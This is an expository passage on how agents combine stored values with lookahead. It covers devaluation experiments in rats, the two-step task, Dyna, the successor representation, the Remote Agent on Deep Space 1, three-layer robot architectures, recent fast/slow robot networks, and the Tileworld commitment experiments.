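The two kinds of learner should behave differently when the value of an outcome changes. Suppose a rat has a stored value of 8 for pressing a lever that delivers food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the pellets make it ill. The stored value is still 8 because the rat hasn't pressed the lever since. A rat that instead predicts that pressing brings pellets, and now finds pellets disgusting, should lose interest in the lever.

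Adams and Dickinson (1981) ran this revaluation test in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and also gave them another type without requiring a press. They then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food it had earned, and the control group an aversion to the other food. Finally, they let both groups press the lever, which no longer delivered anything.

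Each part of the design excludes a simpler explanation. Both groups acquired an aversion, so a general loss of appetite would have affected them alike. The lever delivered no food during the test, so the rats couldn't learn by pressing it and tasting food they now disliked. An unrewarded lever loses stored value, but this happens in both groups, so it can't explain a difference between them.

The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less, both when the two foods had come on separate days and, in another experiment, when they had alternated within each session. Adams and Dickinson also let the rats earn food again and found that the control group's aversion was about as strong as the experimental group's.

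A more recent rat experiment, *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, makes the comparison within each animal. Every rat works for both pellets and a vanilla-flavoured sugar solution. It then gets an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it sick, on days when it has had one of these rewards, and an injection of harmless saline on days when it has had the other.

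Adams and Dickinson's rats learned separately that pressing a lever brings a certain food and that this food brings illness, and they apparently combined the two facts. That meets the working definition of inference except for the timing.

Longer training changes the result. *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (Gershman, Markman and Otto, 2014) recounts an experiment that Adams published in 1982. Rats trained to press for sucrose stopped after the experimenter separately paired sucrose with illness, but rats with much more training kept pressing for a food they no longer wanted. Researchers have since found similar effects of overtraining in people.

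So practice alone can make an animal stop adjusting. The overtrained rat behaves like the agent that kept using its gate table after the goal had moved. But it isn't clear that such a rat predicts anything. It may have a stored value of 8 for pressing, which would be an out-of-date prediction of reward. Or it may have only a strong link from seeing the lever to pressing it, with no stored value, and would press just the same.

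### The two-step task

Devaluing a food is a one-off event, but in the task designed by Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, every trial is a small revaluation test. Seventeen people each did 201 trials. On every trial, they chose between two Tibetan characters, which led to one of two coloured screens. Each character led to its usual screen 70% of the time and to the other 30%. On the coloured screen, they chose between two more options, each with its own chance of paying money. Those chances drifted slowly, so participants had to keep learning.

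The informative trials are the unusual ones. Suppose character A usually leads to the pink screen and B usually leads to the blue one. A participant picks A, lands on blue by the rarer route, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to pick A again, because A came before a win. A model-based learner should switch to B. If the win raises the value of reaching the blue screen by 0.2, A's value rises by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and B's by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

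Participants used both strategies. They tended to repeat a choice that had ended in a win, which is the model-free pattern, and 14 of the 17 clearly showed this effect. But their choices also depended on whether the win had come by the usual route or the rare one, which a purely model-free learner would ignore. Ten people clearly showed this second effect, and 7 of them also showed the first. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based.

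They also scanned the participants' brains, expecting to find a purely model-free signal in the ventral striatum, a region closely linked to dopamine and reward prediction errors. But the signal there reflected both model-free and model-based values, in proportions that matched each person's choices. This counts against two separate systems, one for habits and one for plans, competing for control. It fits better with a single evaluation that combines both kinds of value.

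### Dyna, which plans between actions

These results show that rats and people somehow apply new information to old choices, but not when they do so. Adams and Dickinson's rats might have worked out the consequences of pressing the lever as they stood at it, or earlier in their cages, between getting ill and taking the test.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, had built a program around this possibility by 1990. Dyna keeps both a table of stored values and a world model. Each cycle goes as follows:

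1. The agent looks up the stored values for its present situation and takes the action with the highest one, apart from occasional experiments.
2. It observes the reward and the next situation, and moves the stored value of that action toward what it found.
3. It records in its world model what the action led to.
4. Before it has to act again, it picks a situation and action that it remembers, generates the result from the model, and updates the stored value as if this had really happened. It repeats this as often as time allows.

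Suppose Dyna faces the rat's problem. Its stored value for pressing the lever is 8, its world model includes that pressing brings pellets, and illness has just reduced the value of pellets to zero. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no discounting, one simulated press lowers the value of pressing to 4, and three more lower it to 0.5. When the program next reaches the lever, it doesn't press because the stored value is now low. It would have pressed if it had reached the lever right after the illness, with no time to simulate.

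*Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* accurately describes the program's execution as fully reactive, because "no planning intervenes between perception and action". When it chooses an action, Dyna does exactly what a model-free program does. But it has already done lookahead by then, because its simulations predict the results of actions and its updates compare the values of those results. Under the usual definitions, Dyna switches between reactive and deliberative many times a minute.

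Sutton's *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming* relates one version of Dyna to universal plans. Like Schoppers's robot, Dyna acts from a table filled in by lookahead, so it can act with what *Planning by Incremental Dynamic Programming* calls minimal delay. The important difference is that Dyna keeps the model and continues to update the table. When the goal moves, a Dyna agent adjusts its actions after a delay, while an agent that has only the finished table never adjusts them.

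This makes the revaluation test less informative than it looks. If an agent passes, its knowledge of outcomes must affect what it does, but it may have applied that knowledge before it had to act. To find out when the agent applies it, an experimenter has to interfere with the agent at different times.

### Three minutes of Prokofiev

Gershman and colleagues did this with people. Participants first learned that option A led to one screen and option B to another. Next, they made 20 choices between A and B alone, where A paid 2 cents and B paid 1, and by the end nearly all of them preferred A. They then made 30 choices on the later screens alone. The screen that followed A paid 1 or 2 cents, and the one that followed B paid 10 or 25. Finally, they chose between A and B again, without seeing what they earned.

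No participant had yet experienced B followed by 25 cents as one sequence while money was at stake, so a model-free learner would still prefer A. But the share of choices for B rose from 12% to 56%. It rose less, from 11% to 41%, among participants who had to count tones while they learned what the later screens paid, so the change seems to need mental effort at that stage.

In another experiment, everyone counted tones, and half of the participants then sat quietly for three minutes and listened to a piano piece by Prokofiev before the final choices. Those who had the break chose B 54% of the time, against 40% for those who didn't. The break gave them no new information about the task. Dyna predicts this difference because it simulates during idle time. The last two experiments moved the tone counting to the final choices, where it should have interfered with any planning done at that moment,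 but it had no detectable effect.

The evidence for Dyna is good, but the task is odd in that the final choices paid only for A or B itself, not for the later screens. Choosing B therefore earned less, and someone who planned perfectly would have stuck with A. Gershman and colleagues treat this as support for their account, because a stored value that already includes the later screens would produce the same mistake. Participants might instead have misunderstood what they were being paid for and planned accordingly, but clearer instructions in one of the last two experiments didn't change the result, which makes this less likely. Gershman and colleagues say that other versions of model-based or model-free learning could probably reproduce their findings.

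Brain imaging supports the same conclusion. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* tested 24 people who had to change an early choice because of what they had learned about a later stage. People whose brains showed stronger signs of reactivating earlier parts of the task during rest adjusted better afterwards.

### The successor representation

Dyna stores values and simulates futures to keep them up to date. With the *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, the agent instead stores predictions of where it will be and computes values from them when it has to choose.

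Let P be the matrix of probabilities that each situation leads to each other one, given how the agent usually behaves, and let r be the list of rewards in each situation. The discounted number of future visits to every situation, from every starting point, is

M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, which counts the present situation as one visit. The terms after it count where the agent will be after one step, two steps and so on. As *Reward Bases* shows by rearranging the definition of value, the values of all situations are then

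V = Mr

An agent can learn M from experience with a rule like the temporal-difference one, predicting visits instead of reward.

For example, in a building with two one-way routes, room 1 leads to room 3 and then room 5, which contains a reward of 10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then room 6, which contains a reward of 1. If γ is 0.9, the row of M for room 1 has a 1 for room 1, 0.9 for room 3 and 0.81 for room 5. The value of room 1 is therefore 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and the value of room 2 is 0.81 × 1 = 0.81.

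Now suppose someone swaps the rewards in rooms 5 and 6, and the agent finds out by visiting only those two rooms. It changes two entries in r, multiplies again, and gets the right answer for room 1. Suppose instead that the rewards stay where they are but someone swaps the doors, so that room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. The agent finds this out by starting from rooms 3 and 4. Its row for room 1 will keep predicting a visit to room 5 until the agent has walked the new route from room 1.

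| What the agent stores | Value of room 1 after the rewards swap | Value of room 1 after the doors swap |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Successor representation | 0.81 | 8.1 |
| World model of single steps | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The correct value is 0.81 in both cases. An agent that kept P and recalculated the inverse after the doors moved would also get both right, but it would be planning with a world model. The successor representation needs little computation because the agent stores M and doesn't recalculate it.

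Each row of M is a forecast that the agent stores before it has to choose, although the row doesn't give the order of events. To choose, the agent only has to weight each predicted visit by its reward and add up the results, which is at most a very short inference. An agent may therefore predict in advance but evaluate at the moment of choice, so it isn't enough to ask whether it does its work in advance.

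### Swapped rewards and swapped routes in people

If people use something like M, they should cope better with changed rewards than with changed routes. Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested this in 2017. In their first experiment, 58 people played 20 short games in which they watched sequences of three pictures that ended in a reward. They learned which of two starting pictures led to the better reward. Then the sequences began from the middle picture, and the experimenters swapped the final rewards in some games, the links to them in others, and nothing in the rest. At the end, participants again rated the two starting pictures, which they hadn't seen since the change.

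The participants shifted their preference after a change in the links, but shifted it more after a change in rewards. They took longer to answer after a change in the links, which would make sense if they were working out the answer instead of using a stored forecast.

The second experiment addressed a simpler explanation, that people find it harder to learn new links than new rewards. Its 88 participants moved through the rooms of a castle, and one condition put a large new reward in a room they had previously had reason to avoid. The reward changed which way they should go at an intermediate room, and so where their first choice would lead. Although only a reward had changed, the rows of M were out of date, because M depends on how the agent usually behaves.

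The participants did about as badly here as they did when routes changed. Their odds of switching their first choice were about half as high as after a simple swap of rewards, compared with about 45% as high when routes changed. In both cases, they still switched far more often than when nothing had changed. A successor representation alone can't explain that, so Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine it with planning from a world model.

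It's hard to be sure this mixture is right. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, a newer study that includes 130 low-risk drinkers, uses the same three kinds of change. It compares people's choices with those of several simulated learners, including a model-based learner that picks up new rewards three times as fast as new routes. That is the sort of planner the castle experiment was meant to exclude. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* applies the idea to *latent learning*, in which an animal explores without reward and later uses what it has learned. Since M depends on how the animal moved about, the successor representation gives a reason why the style of exploration should matter later, which a complete map would not.

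### Habits that look like plans

In the two-step task, the usual sign of planning is that people switch their first choice after a win by the rare route. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed by simulation that model-free strategies can produce the same pattern under certain conditions. An agent might learn the rule "if wins have lately come from the blue screen, choose B". To follow this rule, the agent has to remember recent wins but doesn't have to predict where B leads. B leads mostly to blue throughout the experiment, so the rule keeps working and the agent can learn it by ordinary reinforcement, given enough trials.

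Akam and co-workers later changed the task to prevent this. In *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, a study of mice, the usual and rare routes occasionally swap. After each reversal the learned rule gives the wrong answer, but an animal that has noticed the reversal and plans gets it right. In principle, a larger habit that also took account of recent routes could pass too, because a table can match any planner over a finite test. But a mouse would have to learn every entry from practice, which soon becomes implausible. The reversals also let the researchers separate brain activity that predicts the next situation from activity that predicts reward. They found predictions of future states in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain. This is better evidence than any pattern of choices because it comes from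 measuring brain activity directly.

### Plans that look like habits

Feher da Silva and Hare raised the opposite worry, that people who seem partly model-free are really planning with a wrong model. They came to suspect this after giving participants better instructions. Their 2018 poster, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, describes two versions of the task, each with a story that explained the rare routes, one about magic carpets (21 participants) and the other about spaceships (24 participants). With the fuller instructions, people made mainly model-based choices, with little if any model-free influence.

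Mistaken models could explain why participants in other experiments had seemed partly model-free. Someone who misinterprets the rare routes, for example, may make choices that look like a mixture of the two strategies. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), Feher da Silva and Hare showed with simulations that purely model-based agents with mistaken models can produce this pattern. They also found evidence that many participants misunderstand the task in important ways.

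That is a serious problem for anyone who takes the 61% in the original experiment as a measure of habit, but it doesn't show that the original participants were all planners. A good story may correct a participant's confused model of the task, but it may also lead participants to plan when they would otherwise have relied on what won last time. The instructions can't have added a habit system to the brain or removed one, and the overtrained rats are evidence for habits that doesn't depend on instructions.

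People may also plan only when it helps. According to *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, planning in the original two-step task earns hardly any more money than model-free learning. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn to adjust how much they plan to the demands of their environment, and concluded that those demands do guide the choice between planning and model-free control. If so, a fixed percentage of planning, for one person or for people in general, doesn't mean very much.

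Collins and Cockburn object to placing behaviour on a single line from model-free to model-based. A participant who repeats whatever won last time and drops whatever lost may be using only working memory, with no stored values, but will still be placed near the model-free end. A learner may also have a world model and use it for something other than planning, such as working out the reward an unchosen option would have given. The model then improves the stored values, but the learner still chooses by looking them up.

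Their criticism also applies to devaluation. An animal that plans has to identify its goal, search its model for a way to reach it, and carry out the plan. If any of these steps fails, the animal will keep pressing the lever and appear to act from habit. The overtrained rat might have a good model of the lever and the sucrose but no longer consult it, or it might consult the model with an outdated value for sucrose. Pressing rates alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

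Still, Collins and Cockburn's argument is about classifying animals and people from their behaviour, and it doesn't remove the difference between storing a value and computing one. In Dyna, a programmer can point to the line of code that runs the simulation and the line that looks up a stored value. The argument does undermine the habit of using "model-free" to describe everything a learner can do. The term describes how a system learns, and some neural networks trained by model-free methods have learned to plan.

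## The Remote Agent and other layered controllers

Dyna keeps lookahead and stored values in one program. Engineers who build robots and spacecraft more often run a planning program alongside others that respond quickly. NASA tested such a hybrid agent, the Remote Agent, in May 1999 on Deep Space 1, a probe launched the previous October to try out new technology.

Ground controllers usually send a spacecraft a long list of timed commands, but they gave the Remote Agent goals instead. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) reports that there were only two: spend an hour a day working out the probe's orbit, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

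### A planner, an executive and a diagnosis program

The planner turned these goals into a schedule by filling a timeline for each part of the spacecraft with activities and states, such as "engine thrusting" or "camera pointing at this asteroid". A model of the spacecraft contained the rules for combining them. For example, thrusting needed 2,416 watts, had to begin and end with the engine in standby, and had to happen while the spacecraft pointed in one direction. If the spacecraft had to photograph an asteroid but would be facing Earth, the planner added a turn and got its likely duration from the attitude-control software. When its choices left no way to complete the schedule, the planner went back and tried a different one.

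A finished schedule predicted what the spacecraft would be doing and how much power it would draw at each point. Unlike STRIPS, Shakey's planner, the Remote Agent's planner could handle activities that lasted for hours and overlapped. Its evaluation was still fairly crude, as it searched for a schedule that broke no rules and could reject low-priority goals that didn't fit. Each plan took 50 to 90 minutes to generate, so the planner scheduled its own next planning session as an activity.

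The executive carried out the schedule by breaking each activity into commands, which it chose according to the spacecraft's state. If the engine was in standby, the executive set the thrust level, waited for confirmation and then changed the attitude-control mode. If the engine was already running, the executive only had to change the thrust level. It also maintained conditions that had to last. If a device that was supposed to stay on went off, the executive tried to turn it on again, much as a thermostat would.

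The third component, Livingstone, diagnosed faults. It represented each part of the spacecraft as a small machine with a few possible modes, such as on, off and stuck on. Whenever the executive sent a command, Livingstone predicted the spacecraft's next state and the resulting sensor readings. If the actual readings differed, it searched for the most likely combination of working and broken parts that explained them. It could then search the same model for the most efficient way to restore whatever the executive needed.

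These models were qualitative. For instance, they included the direction in which each thruster pushes, but not how hard it pushes. This was enough to deal with a thruster valve that was stuck shut. From the error in the spacecraft's attitude, Livingstone could infer that one of two valves had stuck, but not which one. It didn't need to identify the valve, because switching to another control mode would work around the problem in either case.

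Bernard and colleagues call the executive reactive, but it depended on Livingstone's predictions to confirm that its commands had worked. Most of these predictions were what Butz and colleagues call sensory anticipation, since they helped the agent determine its current state. When Livingstone chose a repair, it also looked a short way ahead. The Remote Agent therefore made predictions in its fast repair loop as well as in its slow planner.

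### The camera that would not turn off

The engineers couldn't be sure that a real fault would occur during the test, so they simulated faults by feeding the Remote Agent false sensor readings. One simulated fault made the camera appear to be stuck on.

The executive sent a command to turn the camera off, and Livingstone predicted readings consistent with the camera being off. The actual readings indicated that it was still on. The executive retried several times, with the same result. The original schedule stayed in force during these attempts because each activity had some spare time for small repairs.

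Livingstone eventually diagnosed the switch as permanently stuck. Later activities might have depended on the camera being off, so the executive discarded the rest of the schedule and put the spacecraft in standby. It then sent the planner a description of the current state. *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* reports that the new plan left the camera on and allowed for the extra power it would use.

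The stuck camera was a kind of revaluation test, because the command to turn it off no longer had its usual effect. The Remote Agent passed without any practice at flying with this fault. The executive could not have passed alone, because repeating the command was useless and the executive had no way to work out a new schedule.

### What the test achieved

The experiment began on Monday 17 May, and the planner immediately backtracked much more than it had in rehearsal, which worried the people watching. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, explain that the spacecraft had a different file of asteroid targets from the one used on the ground. The planner still solved the resulting problem, which was slightly different from the one it had rehearsed. This was an accident, but it is good evidence that the planner was computing its answer on board.

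Early on Tuesday, the Remote Agent failed to turn off the ion engine when it should have. Two processes in the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other, because the programmers had left out a protection against interference between them. This could happen only with particular timing. *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, a release from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the mission, quotes a developer as saying that the bug had never appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth.

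By then, the experiment had met about 70% of its objectives. The team wrote a correction and a new six-hour test overnight. The mission's managers accepted the test but not the correction, which they thought needed more testing, so the same faulty software ran again on Friday. The deadlock didn't recur. A lost message left the Remote Agent with incorrect information about the engine's state, but this did no harm, and the experiment met the rest of its objectives. JPL reports that the agent responded correctly to all four simulated faults.

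The objectives were abilities to demonstrate, such as replanning after a failure, rather than success rates to reach, so meeting 100% of them is less impressive than it sounds. The test also didn't compare the Remote Agent with an ordinary list of commands. Still, it showed that a planner could run a real spacecraft for a day or so and recover when its plan failed.

In testing, the planner accounted for 233 of the project's 580 problem reports, compared with 100 for the executive and 85 for the diagnosis program. In most of the planner problems found in the last few months, the planner was working correctly but couldn't find a schedule in time. The testers had assumed, for instance, that turns took at most 20 minutes, when some took over an hour. Nayak and colleagues found that even in the final version, planning would fail at about 0.5% of possible start times. But the fault that stopped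 the experiment was in the executive, which did no planning.

### Three layers and their memories

The Remote Agent belongs to a family of designs that at least three groups of roboticists developed more or less independently around 1990. In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, Gat (1998) looks at what each layer stores to explain why all the groups chose three layers.

Stored information can go out of date. If one step of a plan has a result the planner didn't predict, the robot may carry out the remaining steps in the wrong place. Gat calls this "running researcher syndrome", because somebody has to chase the robot and press the emergency stop. But a robot that stores nothing may drive into a wall it had already detected, because sonar can lose a wall when the sound bounces off at an angle.

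The three-layer design limits what each layer stores. The names in brackets are from 3T, one version of the design.

| Layer | What it does | What it stores | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller (skills) | Links sensors to motors, for example to follow a wall | As little as possible, and only briefly | Always responds within a short, fixed time |
| Sequencer | Chooses which skill to run next | Memories of the past | Fast compared with changes in the environment, but with no guaranteed limit |
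| Deliberator (planner) | Searches for plans and does other slow work | Predictions of the future | Slow enough that the robot may change skills several times before it finishes |

In *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent Reactive Agents*, Bonasso, Kortenkamp and colleagues illustrate 3T with a robot that repairs the outside of a space station. The planner decides that the robot should go to a camera site, attach itself, unload a repaired camera and detach, but it doesn't have to plan how the robot attaches itself. The sequencer has a procedure for that, with one method for surfaces that a magnet will stick to and another that uses a gripper. It turns on the skills for the appropriate method and waits for a signal that the robot has docked.

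The planner in 3T could also account for ways a person or nature might spoil a plan, and add steps to prevent it. STRIPS could not do this. However, Bonasso and colleagues left the planner out of many of their projects and used only the two lower layers.

Gat measures the layers' speeds against how quickly the environment changes, not in seconds. He notes that the controller could contain a planner if the environment changed slowly enough or the planner were fast enough, but he thought no planner was fast enough for realistic environments. The separation between planning and reacting therefore depends partly on the computer's speed. Model predictive control already uses lookahead in the control loop wherever the calculation can keep up with the process.

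The top layer isn't only for prediction, either. For a 1993 contest, Gat programmed a robot called Alfred to deliver coffee in a maze. Alfred had a map but not its starting position, so it followed walls and recorded its turns until the sequence matched only one place on the map. The deliberator did the matching because it required a search, but this was an inference about where Alfred already was. The deliberator made predictions only when it planned a route from there. Gat's deliberator therefore handles both slow computation and prediction, which need not go together.

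### Layers that run side by side

In most three-layer systems, the planner affects the motors only through the sequencer. The agent in *TouringMachines* (Ferguson, 1992) instead has reactive, planning and modelling layers that each have their own access to what the agent perceives and can propose actions directly, so two layers may propose different actions at the same moment. Ferguson tested this design with simulated vehicles that had to reach their destinations without hitting each other.

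Control rules settle such conflicts. A *censor* keeps a piece of information from reaching a layer, and a *suppressor* keeps a layer's proposed action from reaching the motors. For example, if the planning layer has already found a way round an obstacle, a censor can hide that obstacle from the reactive layer, which would otherwise swerve. The rules resemble the suppression and inhibition in Brooks's robots, except that they are outside the layers.

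TouringMachines also separates planning from much of the prediction. The planning layer works out how to reach the agent's destination, while the modelling layer keeps models of the agent itself and of other vehicles, and projects them forward to find conflicts between goals before they occur. Shakey couldn't make this kind of forecast about a person in a corridor. Without the modelling layer, a vehicle could still plan its route but could only react to other vehicles.

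### Should the distinction go?

One could interpret these designs as evidence that the distinction between deliberative and reactive still applies, but to parts of an agent rather than to whole agents, or that the distinction was a mistake to begin with. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 1989 that researchers should drop the "false dichotomy" between hierarchical planning and reactive control, because a robot could use both.

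Arkin's architecture, AuRA, has a planner that sets up and advises a reactive system. Jörg Müller (1998), in *Architectures and applications of intelligent agents*, classes it as reactive, although he compares how its planner and reactive part work together with how those of the Remote Agent do. This supports Arkin's complaint about sorting whole robots into two types. But Arkin still used the distinction to divide up the robot itself, into one part that plans and another that reacts.

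In *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Aaron Sloman (2008) argues that animals and robots need many subsystems that run at the same time, at different speeds and levels of abstraction. People sometimes cite him as another opponent of the dichotomy, but this is a different point. One type of subsystem is an *alarm mechanism*, which monitors everything else and can take over in an emergency, for example by making an animal freeze or flee. It has to be fast, so it recognises patterns instead of reasoning, and it sometimes gets things wrong. Another subsystem, which Sloman calls *meta-management*, can learn when to ignore the alarms.

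This adds to the list of parts but keeps the old ones, since Sloman still refers to reactive and deliberative capabilities. He also recommends looking for major discontinuities between designs, which suggests he doesn't think they vary continuously.

Some designs fall in between. *Planning in Subsumption Architectures* (Chalfant, 1994) gives each module in a robot like Brooks's a small predictor of what its action will cause. The modules try out plans using imagined sensor readings, so the robot can look ahead without a central planner. In *Reactive Deliberation*, a robot's behaviours bid for control. The robot still has a slower part that deliberates and a faster part that acts, but the slower part has to reconsider goals and actions as often as the environment changes.

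The sequencer is harder to classify, because it neither plans nor simply reacts to sensor readings. The Remote Agent's executive, for example, had a schedule of the states expected at particular times. It used this schedule as a forecast, waiting for each predicted state and treating a missed deadline as a failure. But the executive only checked whether the predictions came true, after the planner had made them.

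The executive chose a method by checking which conditions were true at the time, as PLANEX did for Shakey. It did not compare possible futures. Gat advises that sequencers normally shouldn't search or project into the future, because both take too long. They can switch to a new goal if they have a procedure for it. Otherwise, they need help from a planner.

The sequencer is reactive if "reactive" means choosing without working out consequences at that moment, and having memory doesn't make it partly deliberative. If the word means having no memory, the sequencer is neither reactive nor deliberative. The first definition is more useful here because it places the sequencer in one of the two categories. It still doesn't divide the Remote Agent neatly into a deliberative top layer and a reactive bottom layer, because Livingstone searched for repairs while the executive was working.

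### Robots with a fast and a slow network

Layered control returned in 2025, when companies began running humanoid robots with large neural networks. A network that can interpret a spoken request and a cluttered kitchen is too slow to control fingers directly. *Helix* (2025), from the robot maker Figure, therefore combines two networks. The larger one has 7 billion parameters and interprets images and instructions seven to nine times a second. The smaller one has 80 million parameters and sends commands to the robot's upper body 200 times a second. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) has a similar design, with a slow network that runs 10 times a second and a fast one that produces movements 120 times a second.

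These layers resemble Gat's, but the slow network in each system isn't necessarily a planner. It passes the fast network a set of numbers that the two networks learned to use in training, rather than a named task such as "attach to camera site". Those numbers might encode a forecast, or they might encode only the current scene and the request, in which case the slow network, like Alfred's map matching, would be slow without predicting anything.

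In January 2026, Figure announced Helix 02, which adds a third network that runs 1,000 times a second and handles whole-body balance and coordination. The robot now has three layers, as earlier three-layer controllers did, but its middle layer is a fast policy that moves the limbs rather than a sequencer that records which steps are finished.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) is closer to the older designs. One model breaks a request into steps in ordinary language and monitors progress. A second model turns each step into movements and can generate brief written reasoning before it moves. The slower planning and reasoning both helped in Google DeepMind's tests. Robots got further through long tasks with both models than with the movement model alone, and the movement model did better on multi-step tasks when it could generate written reasoning first.

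That is good evidence that the slower work helps, but not that prediction is the reason. The planning model also has general knowledge, can look things up, and detects when a step has failed, so taking it away removes all of these at once. A more informative test would keep the model and disable only its prediction of what would happen next.

NASA has tried splitting the work between Earth and Mars. It reports that the Perseverance rover made two drives in December 2025, of 210 and 246 metres, using waypoints chosen by an AI model, Anthropic's Claude. The model worked on Earth from orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. Engineers checked the commands on a simulated copy of the rover before sending them. On Mars, Perseverance's own software steered around hazards.

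This arrangement puts planning and reacting about as far apart as they have ever been, but the rover also plans. The model on Earth generated the whole route in advance. As the rover drove, its navigation software planned short stretches of that route by mapping the ground from camera images and comparing possible paths over the next few metres.

### Learning to predict without predicting at run time

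Some recent robot policies are trained to predict video of what the robot's camera will see next, as well as actions. Many also generate this video when they run and use it to choose their movements, which takes a lot of time.

*Fast-WAM* (2026) tests whether a robot needs to predict future video before acting. Its network learns to predict video in training but skips that step when it controls a robot. In simulated tasks and on a real robot, it performed about as well as versions that kept the step, and it responded several times faster. Removing video prediction from training reduced performance much more than skipping it during control.

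For these tasks, most of the benefit seems to come from having learned to predict. The gate table is similar, except that it stored a lookahead agent's choices, while the network in *Fast-WAM* learned its actions from demonstrations. Predicting video probably helped the network by teaching it how objects move and which parts of an image matter.

The experiment doesn't rule out prediction inside the faster network. A network can stop generating video and still represent internally where a cup is about to be. We can't tell from success rates whether it does, and they also come mostly from tasks like those in training, where a well-practised response is often enough. A revaluation test, in which a familiar movement suddenly has a different effect, would better show what the robot loses when it stops generating video.

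## Tileworld: how much planning pays when the world keeps changing

The designer of a layered controller still has to decide how often the planner should run. Replanning takes time, but an agent that doesn't replan may follow a plan that no longer works. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) described a simulated world for measuring this trade-off. In Tileworld, a robot moves around a grid, avoids obstacles and earns points by pushing tiles into holes. Holes appear and disappear at a rate the researcher sets, even while the robot is deciding what to do. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best way to limit deliberation to depend on the environment.

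In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) removed the tiles from Tileworld. Their agent scored by reaching a hole before it vanished, so it had little to decide except which hole to head for and when to deliberate again.

### An agent that commits to plans

The agent ran on the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Georgeff and Lansky developed to control Flakey, a robot at SRI, and described in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (1987). PRS has a database of beliefs, a set of goals, a library of ready-made procedures, and a stack of the procedures it is carrying out, which are its intentions. Researchers call this a *belief-desire-intention* design.

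Georgeff and Lansky's example is a robot that fetches tools on a space station. Its procedure for going to a room is to plan a path, leave the present room and follow the path. These steps are subgoals rather than movements, so the robot doesn't choose how to do each one until it gets there. Each procedure also has a condition for when it applies, which can be a goal, such as being in another room, or a new fact, such as a warning light on one of the station's jets. If the light comes on while the robot is planning its path, the robot can stop, deal with the jet and then go back to fetching the tool.

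PRS mixes deliberating and reacting without giving each its own layer, since one interpreter selects both kinds of procedure from one library. The interpreter selects a procedure mostly by matching conditions, much as in a universal plan, and the programmer has already foreseen what the procedure will achieve. But the path-planning procedures look ahead, using a map of rooms and corridors. Writers on these agents also use "deliberation" to mean deciding which goals to commit to, which an agent could do by ranking its goals without predicting anything.

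### Bold, normal and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff measured an agent's *effectiveness* as its score divided by the highest score it could have achieved. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's speed, how long planning took, and how often the agent reconsidered its plan. A bold agent finished each plan before reconsidering, a normal agent reconsidered after every four steps, and a cautious agent reconsidered after every step.

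Suppose a hole is 12 steps away, each step takes one clock tick, and the agent plans at the start and whenever it reconsiders. The last column shows how long each agent keeps walking toward the hole if planning takes one tick and the hole vanishes just after the seventh tick.

| Agent | Ticks to reach the hole if planning takes 1 tick | If planning takes 4 ticks | Ticks wasted if the hole vanishes |
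|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 13 | 16 | 6 |
| Normal | 15 | 24 | 3 |
| Cautious | 24 | 60 | 1 |

In the experiments, every agent became less effective as the world changed faster, but at different rates. Bold agents did better than cautious ones when the world changed slowly, because the cautious agents spent time rethinking plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, the cautious agents tended to do better, since they noticed sooner that a target had gone or that a better one had appeared. Longer planning times also favoured the bold agents.

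Kinny and Georgeff also tested agents that kept to a plan unless something relevant happened, such as the target disappearing or a nearer hole appearing. These agents did better than the plain bold agent. In the example above, an agent that notices the loss of its target without using any time would take 13 ticks to reach a hole that stays and waste none heading for a hole that has vanished. It gets this advantage by using a test as simple as a thermostat's to decide when to plan.

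The cautious agent responds to changes fastest because it plans the most. The bold agent plans the least and ignores its surroundings while it walks, so it is inactive by the interaction criterion. Reacting and planning increase together in this experiment, although they are usually labelled as opposites.

All three agents also have the same parts and differ only in how often they use the planner. A faster computer would move the point where the curves cross without changing what planning is. Experiments like this can measure when lookahead is worth the time it takes, but they can't show whether planning and reacting are different in kind.

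### When commitment always paid

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the test in a richer Tileworld. The agent now had to keep itself fuelled, could build stockpiles of tiles, and earned more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape. The experiment included 51 trials for each combination of 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change.

This time the most committed agent had a higher average score than the least committed agent at every rate of change, though the difference was not statistically significant in the slowest and fastest worlds. In slow worlds, the agents usually had enough time to consider everything, and in the fastest, both failed at nearly all their tasks. Commitment helped most at the rates in between, when the agents had many options and little time.

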